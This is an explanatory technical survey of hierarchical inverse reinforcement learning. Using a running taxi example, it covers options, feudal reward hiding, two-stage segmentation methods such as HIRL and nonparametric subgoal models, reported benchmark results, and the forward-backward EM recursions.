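# Inferring manager and worker goals from behaviour with hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning

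## What is observed, what is hidden, and what is to be inferred

Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour, assuming that the agent decides at two levels. An upper level, the manager, picks a subtask, and a lower level, the worker, carries it out step by step. The record, or demonstration, lists only states and actions, with no labels showing where one subtask ends and the next begins, or what each subtask was for. The agent can be an animal or a machine. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, give examples of a mouse in a labyrinth that alternates between seeking water and returning home, and a robot arm that reaches, grasps and places within one recording.

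Suppose a taxi driver collects a passenger at a hotel, stops for petrol and drives on to the airport. The observer has only the log from the car's tracker, which records each junction and the turn the driver takes there. To explain the ride hierarchically, the observer has to infer where the first leg ends, what the driver's goal was on each leg, and why somebody bound for the airport would choose these two legs in this order. The division into legs is a segmentation, and the whole explanation, including the goals, is a decomposition.

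### Rewards and choices

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. In the taxi log a state is a junction and an action is a turn. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

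$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value $V_\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')$$

These are textbook definitions; Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, build their survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning on them.

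Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Ng and Russell introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is the route model in Google Maps, which learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips.

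No reward follows from behaviour alone. The observer has to assume something about how the agent turns reward into action. The simplest assumption is that the agent always takes the best action, but then a single wrong turn rules out every reward under which it was wrong. Most of the literature assumes a Boltzmann policy instead:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

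Here $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. Suppose one turn is worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 1. The driver takes the better turn with probability 50% at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. The formula has more than one justification. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) points to a derivation in which the agent trades off better choices against the effort of working them out. In the economics literature that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent chooses perfectly, and its choices look random because it sees things that the observer does not.

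$Q$ depends on a less visible assumption about whether the agent will act perfectly from the next step on or keep making the same noisy choices. Cundy and Filan assume noisy choices, while Sheng and colleagues assume perfect ones. The same choice probabilities generally imply different rewards under these two assumptions, so the rewards in the two papers may not be comparable even where the data are.

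To fit a reward, the observer tries candidates, computes the Boltzmann policy for each, and keeps those that make the recorded actions probable. Even without a hierarchy, many rewards fit the same policy equally well. The hierarchical problem arises when no single fixed reward can explain the recorded actions. For example, a reward that draws the taxi to the petrol station will draw it back as soon as it leaves. If the state included the fuel level, the reward could depend on it and this problem would disappear, but the log does not record fuel.

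### Options and feudal managers

The usual formal unit for a subtask is the option. An option $o$ has three parts:

- a start set $I_o$, the states in which the agent may begin it;
- a policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, which chooses actions while the option is in force;
- a termination probability $\psi_o(s)$, the chance that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$.

"Drive to the petrol station" is an option that may start anywhere in town, follows the roads towards the station, and ends there with probability 1. It has a subgoal, which is a state or region for the worker to reach. Some options have no subgoal, such as "follow the ring road for a while", which could end at each junction with probability 0.1. Cundy and Filan treat a single action, such as a turn, as a degenerate option that ends after one step, so one formula covers both single actions and longer options. The manager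 is a policy $\mu(o \mid s)$ over the options available in each state.

None of this determines what the worker wants. Dayan and Hinton (1992) gave a drastic answer in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and put a manager in charge of each region at each level. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region. The order became part of the state from which the lower level chose its own action.

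The most important rule for inference is what Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding. A manager rewards the level below for doing as it was told, whether or not this serves the manager's own goal. A dispatcher following this rule pays a driver for reaching the petrol station as ordered, even if the passenger misses her flight, and pays nothing to a driver who ignores the order and gets her to the flight on time. Workers can therefore become very good at subtasks that the manager should not have set, so a worker's skill at a subtask is not evidence that setting it was a good idea.

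Dayan and Hinton also hide information from managers. A manager sees the world only at the grain of its own orders, a district rather than a junction, so its choices may have depended on much less than the log contains. They note that what happens next can depend on details the manager cannot see, in which case the manager's problem is no longer Markov and may be insoluble. An order has no preset meaning beyond the behaviour it comes to produce in the level below. The names of options are therefore arbitrary to an observer, who could swap the labels "option 1" and "option 2" throughout without changing anything of substance.

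### How a demonstration comes about

With options in hand, the production of a demonstration is a loop. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, write it out in full. At each time $t$, with the agent in state $s_t$ and the previous option $o_{t-1}$ still in force:

1. The option ends with probability $\psi_{o_{t-1}}(s_t)$. Write $b_t = 1$ if it ends and $b_t = 0$ if it does not.
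2. If $b_t = 1$, the manager draws a new option $o_t$ from $\mu(\cdot \mid s_t)$. If $b_t = 0$, the old one stays, so $o_t = o_{t-1}$.
3. The worker draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi_{o_t}(\cdot \mid s_t)$.
4. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, drawn from $p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$.

Zhang and Paschalidis add a small fixed chance that a continuing option is replaced by a random one, which makes their proofs easier. If that chance is zero, their model is the same as the loop above.

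The observer sees $s_t$ and $a_t$. The options $o_t$ and the endings $b_t$ stay hidden, and so do the policies and rewards that produced them. To find out how probable a demonstration is under a proposed hierarchy, the observer has to add up every hidden history that could have led to it. If the manager makes a fresh choice at the start, so that $b_1 = 1$, the likelihood is

$$P(s_{2:T}, a_{1:T} \mid s_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \; \sum_{o_{1:T},\, b_{2:T}} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(b_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1})\, P(o_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1}, b_t)\, \pi_{o_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

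The three factors on the right correspond to the first three steps of the loop. The fourth step contains nothing hidden, so it is outside the sum.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a taxi passes two junctions and goes north at both. The driver goes north with probability 0.9 under the option "petrol" and 0.6 under "airport". The manager picks either option half the time, each option has a 0.2 chance of ending at the second junction, and the car always goes where the driver steers it. Six hidden histories could have produced this log. The most likely is "petrol" without interruption, with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.324$. The six probabilities add up to 0.5805, so given the log, this history has a probability of 56%. A change from "petrol" to "airport" has a probability of about 5%. A history in which "petrol" ended and the manager chose it again has 7%,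 and an observer could not distinguish it from uninterrupted "petrol". A log is usually consistent with several segmentations like this, each with its own probability.

Six histories are easy to list. With $K$ options and $T$ steps there are $K(K+1)^{T-1}$ of them, which for two options and twenty steps is about 2.3 billion. Cundy and Filan do enumerate the option sequences that fit a record, and they report that the number grows exponentially as more states become possible destinations. Zhang and Paschalidis avoid the list with a running total for each option. Let $F_t(o)$ be the combined probability of all histories that explain the actions up to time $t$ and have option $o$ in force at $t$. Leaving out the transition factors, which are common to all histories,

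$$F_t(o) = \pi_o(a_t \mid s_t) \Big[ \big(1-\psi_o(s_t)\big) F_{t-1}(o) + \mu(o \mid s_t) \sum_{o'} \psi_{o'}(s_t)\, F_{t-1}(o') \Big]$$

The first term in the brackets covers the case where the current option continues, and the second covers the case where the manager chooses again. With two options, a sequence of twenty steps now takes twenty updates, each of two numbers.

### Policies, worker rewards and the manager's reward

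The likelihood above contains a manager's policy, worker policies and termination probabilities, but no reward. An observer can estimate the policies and termination probabilities directly, without going on to infer rewards. This is hierarchical imitation learning, the problem Zhang and Paschalidis address. Its practical advantage is that the observer needs no model of the roads, because the transition probabilities are outside the sum.

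To recover worker rewards, the observer must also assume that each option has its own reward $r_o$ and that $\pi_o$ is the Boltzmann policy for that reward. Because $Q$ depends on the transition probabilities, Sheng and colleagues also need a known or estimated transition model. In return, the observer can predict behaviour in circumstances outside the record. If the bridge on the way to the petrol station closes, a recovered policy still prescribes driving straight on and gives no information about roads the driver never took, whereas a recovered reward for reaching the station can be used to compute a detour. Rawat and Rust make the same case for economics with Danish car taxes, which had been high for so long that past behaviour held little direct evidence about the effects of lower ones. Economists estimated buyers' preferences under the old rates and used them to compute the effects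 of other rates. Sheng and colleagues likewise call rewards more compact than policies and easier to transfer when the dynamics change. That advantage holds only if the recovered reward is the right one, which a good fit to the record does not establish, because many rewards fit.

The manager's reward is a separate target again. Here the observer assumes that the manager chooses among options as a Boltzmann agent chooses among actions:

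$$\mu(o \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_M Q_M(s,o)\big), \qquad Q_M(s,o) = R_M(s,o) + \sum_{s',\tau} \gamma^{\tau}\, p(s',\tau \mid s,o)\, V_M(s')$$

In this formula, $p(s',\tau \mid s,o)$ is the probability that option $o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$ after $\tau$ steps, $R_M(s,o)$ is the discounted reward the manager collects while the option runs, and $V_M$ is the manager's value function. All these terms depend on how the worker behaves, so mistakes about the worker lead to mistakes about the manager. There is also much less data on the manager, since a log of two hundred turns might contain only two of its decisions.

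Published methods cover different parts of this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels each step of an animal's behaviour with a hidden intention (a "mode" in the paper), and each intention has its own reward. The probability of the next intention depends on the current one and on the animal's location. A mouse that has just drunk water and is still beside the port is more likely to switch intentions than one that has wandered far off. Sheng and colleagues instead use a recurrent neural network to compute the probability of each intention from the history so far. Both methods model when the agent switches, but neither models what it gains by switching.

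| Work | Worker policies | Worker rewards | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Paschalidis | estimated directly | none | a policy over options, without a reward |
| Ke and colleagues | follow from the rewards | one per intention | switching probabilities, without a reward |
| Sheng and colleagues | follow from the rewards | one per intention | a network that reads the history, without a reward |
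| Cundy and Filan | supplied, or inferred under a prior | none of their own | Boltzmann choice among options under the agent's one reward |

### One shared reward or one for each level

Cundy and Filan need only one reward because they treat hierarchy as a shortcut in planning. Their agent plans with practised skills that suit its preferences imperfectly. In their version of a well-known taxi problem, the driver wants to reach a landmark and knows the way to a workplace in the cell next to it, so the driver goes to work first and then one cell west. Each move normally carries a penalty of 1, but up to five cells can be entered without penalty, and the observer has to find out which. An observer who does not know about the habit can explain the detour only as noise or as a sign of penalty-free cells along the route. In Cundy and Filan's everyday example, a person takes a taxi across town without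 ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that the person enjoys sitting in taxis.

In a feudal hierarchy, the worker has its own reward. Klissarov and colleagues note more generally that many methods train each option on an option reward, which is internal to the agent and distinct from the environment's reward, while others train all options on one shared objective. Dayan and Hinton mention work by Jameson, also from 1992, on two systems that learned to balance a pole. In one, the lower level learned to obey commands, and in the other, both levels received the same reinforcement from the world. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies*, later compared the two arrangements for groups of agents. They found that workers rewarded for reaching a manager's subgoals did substantially better than agents with a shared reward, provided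 the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. This result is about learning, and gives an observer no reason to presume that a given animal or driver is built that way.

The difference between the two arrangements shows most clearly at the point where an option ends. If both levels serve one reward, the value of arriving in state $s'$ with option $o$ in force is

$$u(o,s') = \big(1-\psi_o(s')\big)\, q(s',o) + \psi_o(s')\, v_\mu(s')$$

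where $q(s',o)$ is the value of carrying on with the option and $v_\mu(s')$ is the value of handing control back to the manager. The value that the worker assigns to the state in which its option ends is its exit value, and here it equals the manager's value of that state. Suppose the petrol station has a west and an east entrance and the airport lies to the east. A driver with one shared reward will go a little out of the way to finish at the east entrance, because the rest of the trip is shorter from there. A feudal driver, paid on arrival at the station, takes whichever entrance is nearer. Under a shared reward, then, the details of the first leg carry information about the airport. Under separate rewards they carry none, and the observer can learn what the manager wants only from the orders it gives.

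### Names that mislead

Some methods are called hierarchical but do not recover a manager's goal. Sheng and colleagues compare their model with "hierarchical inverse Q-learning", whose upper level is a Markov chain over intentions. The next intention depends only on the current one, not on the state, and the chain has no reward. A method of this kind recovers several rewards and a pattern of switching between them. Ke and colleagues call the same work multi-intention inverse Q-learning, which is a better description and closer to its title, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023).

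Symbols also change meaning between papers. The letter $\beta$ stands for rationality in Cundy and Filan, for the termination probability in Klissarov and colleagues, and for the discount factor in Rawat and Rust.

Two unrelated algorithms are called SWIRL. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, use the name for Sequential Windowed Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a method for robots that divides a task into shorter subtasks and then learns a local reward for each. Ke and colleagues (2025) use it for "switching IRL", which infers the intentions and their rewards together. From here on, SWIRL means Ke and colleagues' method.

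## Cutting demonstrations into subtasks before fitting rewards

Two-stage methods avoid summing over every hidden history by first cutting each demonstration into segments, using some cue other than reward, and then fitting rewards as though the cuts were known. With the labels fixed, the second stage is ordinary IRL, so the result depends heavily on the cue. In robotics, the cue is usually a change in how the agent moves.

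### Subgoals from changes in motion

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, give a complete method of this kind. The name is short for hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, and the method comes from the group behind the robotic SWIRL. They assume that within one subtask the motion roughly follows one linear rule,

$$x_{t+1} = A_i\, x_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is a list of measurements such as position, heading and speed, $A_i$ is a matrix belonging to subtask $i$, and $w_t$ is noise. A boundary is a moment when the matrix changes. A car pulling forward past a gap and the same car reversing into it follow different rules. The procedure has five steps:

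1. Turn each recorded state and action into measurements $x_t$, and slide a window of a few consecutive steps along every demonstration.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to all the windows. If $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are jointly Gaussian, the expected next value is a linear function of the current one, so each component of the mixture stands for one linear rule. A Dirichlet-process prior lets the data determine the number of components. Wherever the most probable component changes from one step to the next, mark a change point.
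3. Pool the change points from all demonstrations and fit a second mixture to their locations. Each cluster becomes a subgoal region, and their order in time gives a sequence $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$.
4. Add to the state a record of the regions reached so far.
5. Run IRL on the enlarged state.

The clustering in steps 2 and 3 is called transition-state clustering, which the group had developed earlier for recordings of surgery. It estimates only where the matrices $A_i$ change, not the matrices themselves, so it can work with very few demonstrations (five in most of the tests).

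The clusters are subgoals only if the agent's motion changes where it reaches a target. Krishnan and colleagues derive this in an appendix for one kind of agent, which steers towards each target with a correction proportional to the remaining distance and switches to the next target once it is close enough. A taxi driver would often break the assumption. A bend in the road changes the driver's motion while the destination stays the same. A driver who has to pass a checkpoint on a straight motorway can pass it at constant speed, leaving no change point.

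### A record of progress

Even with the right regions, the agent needs to know which of them it has already visited. Krishnan and colleagues built a grid world with two goals, 0 and 1, separated by a narrow passage, and rewarded the agent for reaching goal 1 only if it had already visited goal 0. An agent in the passage should head one way early in the task and the other way later. A policy that depends only on the cell must use the same action probabilities both times, so Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates $Q$ by trial and error, performed poorly in the passage.

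HIRL adds a vector $v$ of $k$ bits to the state, with one bit for each region. Bit $i$ turns to 1 when the agent enters $\rho_i$, provided that bit $i-1$ is already 1. Because of this condition, only $k+1$ patterns can occur, so a task with five subgoals has six times as many states as it would without $v$. Storing the full history would make the number of states grow exponentially with time.

The reward comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann idea to whole demonstrations. The probability of a demonstration $d$ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

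$$P(d) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_t \big[ f(s_t,a_t)^\top \theta_f + v_t^\top \theta_s \big] \Big)$$

Here $f$ lists the measured features, and the observer fits the weights $\theta_f$ and $\theta_s$. Krishnan and colleagues describe the outcome as a sequence of local rewards, one per subtask. In this formula, however, $\theta_f$ is the same throughout the task, and reaching a region only adds a constant bonus to every step from then on. In a ten-step taxi ride with a bonus of 1 for each of two regions, the petrol station and then the airport, a driver who reaches the station at step 4 and the airport at step 8 collects 7 + 3 = 10. A driver who goes straight to the airport collects nothing, because the airport bit cannot turn to 1 before the petrol bit. The bonuses enforce the order, but the formula cannot represent a driver who prefers quiet roads on one leg and fast ones on the other.

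### What the parking tests measured

Krishnan and colleagues judged inferred rewards by how quickly a new Q-learning agent learned from them. In the main test, a simulated car had to stop between two parked cars, within 15 degrees of the correct angle, in at most 200 time-steps. At each step, the steering had a 0.1 probability of slipping by 5 degrees, and a collision ended the attempt. HIRL used five demonstrations to find two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. In a harder version, the agent could not observe its own speed.

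According to the abstract, the learner reached 80% success in 32% fewer time-steps with HIRL's reward than with maximum-entropy IRL alone, and converged up to six times faster on a task the abstract does not name. The body of the paper reports a larger gain at the lower threshold of 60% success, which HIRL reached in about a third of the time-steps. After 1,250 attempts, the success rate was 93% with HIRL, 60% with plain IRL and 17% with a classifier trained to copy the demonstrated actions.

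The best success rates reached at any point in training help to separate the contributions of the subgoals and of the fitted reward:

| Reward given to the learner | Speed visible | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The task's default reward | 0.911 | 0.311 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, no subgoals | 0.950 | 0.444 |
| Distance to the next subgoal, no IRL | 0.991 | 0.934 |
| HIRL | 0.965 | 0.958 |

When speed was hidden, most of the improvement came from the subgoals and the record of progress. A learner that received only its distance to the next region did almost as well as one with a fitted reward, although it learned more slowly. The published measures of learning speed may be unreliable. The entries for HIRL and plain IRL match to three decimals in both a grid world and fully observed parking, so one of those columns probably contains a copying error.

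These results show that the inferred rewards are useful for training, but not that the demonstrators had these subgoals. A reward that gives credit for progress in roughly the right direction speeds up learning whether or not the demonstrators were aiming for the points where it gives credit. When Krishnan and colleagues knew a task's true structure, they measured how much reward agents earned, which came within 10% of what was possible with perfect knowledge, but they did not compare the positions of the inferred subgoals with the true ones.

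The method did badly on two tasks designed to show its weaknesses. In a maze with a single route to the exit, the extra subgoals added no information, and learning was 60% slower than with plain IRL. In a pinball game, every bounce off an obstacle started a new linear rule, so the method split the demonstration at collisions unrelated to the player's aims.

HIRL also has no equivalent of the manager's reward. If a driver always stops for petrol before going to the airport, the method recovers that order, but not whether the driver needed fuel or liked the station's café. Krishnan and colleagues sketch a model whose upper level picks the next subtask and has its own reward, but they leave the algorithm to future work.

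### Grouping actions by the goal that explains them

The observer can avoid mistaking a bend in the path for a boundary between subtasks by looking at goals instead of motion. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put two actions in the same group if one simple goal, called a subgoal, makes both sensible. Each subgoal is a single state $g$, with a positive reward there and zero everywhere else. "Nonparametric" means that the number of subgoals isn't fixed in advance.

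Their model has a prior over groupings and a likelihood for actions. The prior is the Chinese restaurant process, in which each action joins a group as a customer joins a table, preferring the crowded ones. Let $z_i$ be the group of action $i$, and $n_j$ the number of other actions in group $j$. With $N$ actions in all,

$$P(z_i = j \mid z_{-i}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_j}{N-1+\eta} & \text{for an existing group } j \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta}{N-1+\eta} & \text{for a new group} \end{cases}$$

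where $z_{-i}$ stands for all the other assignments. A larger $\eta$ makes new subgoals more likely. The same kind of prior lies behind the Gaussian mixtures in HIRL. The likelihood $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the usual Boltzmann policy with $Q^*_g$ in place of $Q$. Here $Q^*_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an agent that is heading for $g$ and expects to act perfectly from the next step on.

Multiplying the two together, with a prior $P(g)$ over subgoals, gives the probability of a full explanation:

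$$P(a, z, g \mid s) = P(z) \prod_j P(g_j) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_{z_i})$$

Twenty actions can form about 52 trillion different groupings, so the observer cannot score them all. Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. After many sweeps, the draws approximate the probabilities of the explanations given the data. Each sweep redraws every assignment and every subgoal:

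$$P(z_i = j \mid \text{rest}) \propto \begin{cases} n_j\, \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_j) & \text{existing group} \\ \eta\, \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_{\text{new}}) & \text{new group, with } g_{\text{new}} \text{ drawn from } P(g) \end{cases}$$

$$P(g_j = g \mid \text{rest}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i:\, z_i = j} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Suppose a log has twenty turns, and the sampler is redrawing the label of one eastward turn. Of the other nineteen, twelve belong to "petrol" and seven to "airport". A driver heading for petrol would make this turn with probability 0.1, and one heading to the airport with probability 0.6. The newly drawn candidate destination is the hospital, which would give the turn probability 0.8, and $\eta = 1$. The weights for petrol, airport and hospital are 1.2, 4.2 and 0.8, so the turn goes to "airport" with probability 68%, to "petrol" with 19% and to a new "hospital" group with 13%.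 The sampler then uses the second formula to redraw each group's destination. If a group has three turns, and one destination gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 while another gives 0.6 to each, the products are 0.36 and 0.216. With equal priors, the sampler picks the first destination 62.5% of the time.

To save computation, Michini and How consider only visited states as subgoals. They can then compute $Q^*_g$ once for each distinct state in the demonstrations and reuse it, whereas most IRL algorithms solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward. But this assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal. If the taxi breaks down on the way to the airport, for example, the airport is not among the candidate subgoals.

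Each sweep can revise both groups and goals, so this part of the method already estimates them jointly. But it does not use order, so a group can contain the second, ninth and fourteenth turns of a ride. This makes it easy to handle cyclic tasks, where the agent ends where it began. To obtain options that can run in sequence, a later paper by the same researchers adds a separate step that arranges the finished subgoals by their distances and by the order in the recording.

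### Subgoals in space and time

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, show the problems caused by ignoring order and place. If twelve of twenty turns belong to "petrol" and $\eta = 1$, Michini and How's prior predicts that the next turn serves "petrol" with probability 12/21, or 57%, at every junction, including the one outside the departures hall. The model also has difficulty telling a careless turn from a real change of plan, because it penalises an isolated switch of subgoal no more than a lasting one.

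Their replacement links each item either to itself or to another item, with nearer items more likely to be linked. Items connected by a chain of links share a subgoal. In the spatial version, the items are states, and the distance is the expected number of steps from one to the other, so a one-way street can make it longer in one direction. In the temporal version, the items are recorded actions, and the distance is the time between them. The spatial version allows only one subgoal per state, so it has to treat different choices at the same junction as noise. It is the right model if the agent's reward never changes and the state contains everything the agent takes into account. The temporal version suits a driver whose destination changes during the ride, or whose fuel gauge the observer cannot see.

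Šošić and colleagues also change the likelihood. In the Boltzmann formula, the size of the assumed reward affects how rational the agent appears. Let two turns have values 0.9 and 0.8, with $\beta = 10$. The odds in favour of the better turn are 2.7 to 1. If the observer doubles the reward at the destination, they become 7.4 to 1, although nothing about the driver has changed. The formula also favours subgoals at walls and corners, where a blocked agent stays put and collects the reward repeatedly. Their remedy is to rescale the values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1:

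$$Q^{\bullet}_g(s,a) = \frac{Q^*_g(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q^*_g(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q^*_g(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q^*_g(s,a')}$$

The best action is now always $e^{\beta}$ times as likely as the worst, whatever the units of reward. This greatly reduces the bias towards corners, but it can exaggerate small differences. If the only two routes differ by a second, they still score 0 and 1, so a driver's choice between them counts as strong evidence.

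In experiments, the new model predicted behaviour better than Michini and How's model and other IRL methods on every task. It did so even when the true reward was spread over many states, so that the demonstrator was not pursuing separate subgoals. A subgoal model can therefore predict well when the subgoals it infers are not real, so accurate prediction is only weak evidence that they are.

Some subtasks, such as driving smoothly or keeping to the right-hand lane, cannot be defined as reaching a particular state. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015), in *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning*, allow each skill to have a general reward function and assume that the demonstrator is optimising it. In their model, every step has a hidden label that depends on the previous label, and several demonstrations can share a library of skills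 of unknown size. This reward segmentation comes closer to recovering worker rewards than a list of goal states does. Šošić and colleagues object to the amount of computation it requires, because every sampling step involves several rounds of IRL, whereas Michini and How need only a stored table. Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, also leave the number of skills open, but they learn options without rewards.

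### Students, hospitals and slide shows

HIRL still serves as a baseline. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) adapted it to settings where the learning algorithm cannot practise, and compared it with newer methods on students' decisions in a probability tutoring program. For each of ten problems, the student chose to work alone, work with the program or read a worked solution. Islam used data from 89 students who had gained most from the course, and always trained the models on earlier semesters and tested them on a later one. Islam also used three sets of hospital records on preventing septic shock. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking of the choices would score 1.

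| Method | Students | MIMIC-III | CCHS | Mayo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody (EDM) | 0.801 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 0.640 |
| Several rewards, one per demonstration (EM-EDM) | 0.847 | 0.779 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Adapted HIRL | 0.688 | 0.754 | 0.601 | 0.432 |
| THEMES | 0.879 | 0.935 | 0.614 | 0.645 |

THEMES, which Islam helped to develop, cuts demonstrations by patterns in the states and then learns a policy for each group of segments. Adapted HIRL did better than the single reward on two hospital datasets and much worse on the student data. It also scored below EM-EDM, which does not cut demonstrations, on every dataset, though by very little on CCHS. The comparison is not quite fair to the original HIRL, because Islam replaced its reinforcement-learning stage and because the student data consist of 130 features, such as hints requested and time per step, for which linear motion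 towards a target has no obvious meaning. The scores also measure prediction of the next action, and there was no record of the students' real goals to check the results against.

A few fixed rules can split recordings of computer use into subtasks. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) start a new segment when the user moves to another part of the interface or switches to a different type of action, and they keep together keystrokes that form one operation. Seven recorded actions for making a title bold and setting it in 36-point type become three labelled subgoals: select the title, make it bold, and change the size.

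Xing and colleagues gave such recordings to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for 85 tasks in Google Slides. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, it succeeded on 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a plain list of actions and 90.7% with the grouped version. On 42 precisely worded tasks, no format helped. The grouped version solved two more vague tasks than the plain list, and the model had solved both without any demonstration. Grouping thus prevented some confusion that the plain list had caused, but it solved no task that the model had failed both without a demonstration and with the plain list. The study did not fit rewards, and it tested whether the grouping helps another agent, not whether the user thought in those steps.

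### Boundaries that the first stage misses

The main weakness of two-stage methods is that the second stage cannot add a boundary that the first stage missed. Suppose the first stage overlooks the petrol stop and treats the whole ride as one subtask. At ten junctions, the driver went north on the way to the station and south on the way back. One fixed reward implies one probability $p$ of going north at each junction, so the two choices there have a joint probability of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. With the boundary in place, two rewards that each make the correct turn 90% likely would give 0.81. Over all ten junctions, the joint probability is at most about one in a million with one reward, compared with 12% with two. The best single reward makes the driver indifferent between north and south at every one of these junctions, and more rides with the same missing boundary would only make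 the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Šošić and colleagues make this criticism of HIRL, in which each stage passes on only its single best estimate, and of an earlier robot-learning method by Niekum and colleagues. HIRL is partly protected because it pools change points across recordings, so if one recording lacks a boundary, the others can supply it. Pooling does not help with a subgoal like the motorway checkpoint, which leaves no trace in anyone's motion. An extra boundary usually does less harm than a missing one, since the stretches on either side can receive the same reward, but in HIRL it adds a compulsory stop.

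The obvious remedy is to use the fitted rewards to adjust the boundaries. THEMES does this by feeding a reward learned at the upper level back into the cutting, and Islam also tested it without this feedback. The feedback raised the score from 0.875 to 0.879 on the student data, from 0.606 to 0.645 on the Mayo records, and by 0.006 on each of the other two datasets. All of these gains except the one on the Mayo records are smaller than the variation between test runs.

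## Estimating segments and rewards together

An observer can weight every possible segmentation by its probability instead of committing to one set of boundaries. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess at the whole hierarchy and alternates between two steps. The E-step computes how probable each option is at each point of the record, given the current guess. The M-step refits the hierarchy using those probabilities as weights, so a turn with a 70% chance of belonging to "petrol" counts as 0.7 of a turn for "petrol" and 0.3 for "airport". Each round raises the likelihood of the record or leaves it unchanged, and the observer stops when it no longer rises.

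### Forward and backward passes

The running total $F_t(o)$ introduced for the taxi log covers the record up to time $t$. To refit the manager, the E-step also has to separate the cases where an option carried on ($b=0$) from those where the manager had just chosen it ($b=1$):

$$F_t(o,0) = \pi_o(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(1-\psi_o(s_t)\big)\,F_{t-1}(o)$$

$$F_t(o,1) = \pi_o(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mu(o \mid s_t) \sum_{o'} \psi_{o'}(s_t)\,F_{t-1}(o')$$

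The sum of the two is $F_t(o)$. A second pass starts at the end of the record and works backwards. Let $H_t(o)$ be the probability of everything after time $t$, given that option $o$ is in force at $t$, again without the transition factors. Then $H_T(o) = 1$, and

$$H_t(o) = \big(1-\psi_o(s_{t+1})\big)\,\pi_o(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\,H_{t+1}(o) + \psi_o(s_{t+1}) \sum_{o'} \mu(o' \mid s_{t+1})\,\pi_{o'}(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\,H_{t+1}(o')$$

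Multiplying the two passes gives the weights that the M-step needs. With $P = \sum_o F_T(o)$,

$$w_t(o,b) = \frac{F_t(o,b)\,H_t(o)}{P}, \qquad e_t(o) = \frac{F_{t-1}(o)\,\psi_o(s_t)}{P} \sum_{o'} \mu(o' \mid s_t)\,\pi_{o'}(a_t \mid s_t)\,H_t(o')$$

Here $w_t(o,b)$ is the probability that option $o$ is active at $t$, where $b$ indicates whether the manager made a new choice at $t$, and $e_t(o)$ is the probability that $o$ was active at $t-1$ and ended on arrival at $s_t$. These are the recursions of Zhang and Paschalidis for the case where options never fail at random.

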